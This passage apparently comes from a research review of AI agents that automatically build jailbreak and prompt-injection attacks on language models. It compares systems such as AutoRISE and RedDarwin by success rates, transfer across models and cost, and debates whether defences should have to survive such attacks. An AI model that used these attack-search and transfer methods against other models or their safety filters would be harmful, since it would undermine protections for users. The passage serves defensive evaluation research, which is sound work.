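| Grok 4 | 21.0% | 10.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.0% | 1.2% |

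The agent developed these attacks partly on GPT-4.1, a larger relative of GPT-4.1-mini. Excluding GPT-4.1-mini reduces the gain to 8.5 points. The existing attacks were also lists of prompts that the researchers sent unchanged. Beating them shows that AutoRISE produces a strong test set, but a comparison with other attackers given the same time and money would be more informative about searching over programs.

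The agent developed a second set of attacks against two better-defended models. These succeeded 35.7% of the time on average, with rates of 40% to 45% on four of the five models and 8.5% on GPT-5.2. Using harder targets seems to have produced attacks that depend less on weaknesses in one company's models, much as suffixes developed against well-defended models transfer better. Creating both sets cost $116.

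A program that worked once may not work elsewhere. In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) had several systems search for attacks on coding agents, then allowed one attempt at each new task. AutoRISE's programs averaged 32.8%, the best result among the earlier systems. The attacks published with the three benchmarks did slightly better, at about 37%.

Mao and colleagues' own system, which stores explanations instead of programs, reached 47.0%. Before designing an attack, the agent must write down why it should work and what evidence would prove that explanation wrong. The system relies on an explanation only after at least three confirmations. Removing the component that reviews these explanations lowered success during the search only slightly, from 74.0% to 72.5%, but lowered success on new tasks by 17.8 points. An agent's score during the search can therefore be a poor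 guide to how well its attacks will work on new tasks. *RedDarwin* (2026) instead maintains a population of attack programs, which it modifies and recombines.

### Should every defence have to survive this?

*Claudini* argues that attacks from such agents should be the minimum test for any new defence, and that a defence that fails it has no credible claim to robustness. It also argues that anyone who proposes a new attack should compare it with tuned versions of older ones.

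The second recommendation is easy to accept because tuning alone cut GCG's average loss from 4.43 to 3.26. A new attack can therefore look better than an old one just because its developers tuned it and left the old one at its default settings.

There is a good case for the first as well. Tests with fixed attacks have repeatedly made weak defences look strong, and most research groups can now afford an agent. The subscriptions in these experiments cost $20 to $200, and each run used five graphics cards. GPT-5.5 took about 19 minutes per experiment, or roughly 32 hours for 100 experiments.

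The Meta-SecAlign result supports the claim only indirectly, though, because the agents developed better general-purpose attacks without studying that defence, and the researchers then ran those attacks on it. The run against the safety filter is closer to the proposed test, but it covers only one model. The method also needs gradients and a loss that falls gradually as an attack improves. A defence that limits what an agent is allowed to do may provide neither, so a tester would need something closer to AutoRISE.

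Passing the test would mean much less than failing it. Nasr and colleagues call robustness to automated attacks necessary but not sufficient, and warn developers against treating particular attacks as targets to beat. *AutoDojo* (2026) offers a cheap test in which a language model adapts prompt injections to each defence, and finds that some defences remain effective, especially those built into the system around the model. But *APEX* (2026), which describes a defence for AI agents, found that AutoDojo did little better than the original fixed attacks when used with one particular model, and left it out of the reported results because it was too weak a test of the defence. Anyone who reports that a defence survived an automated attacker should therefore also report how often that attacker succeeds against the same model with the defence switched off.
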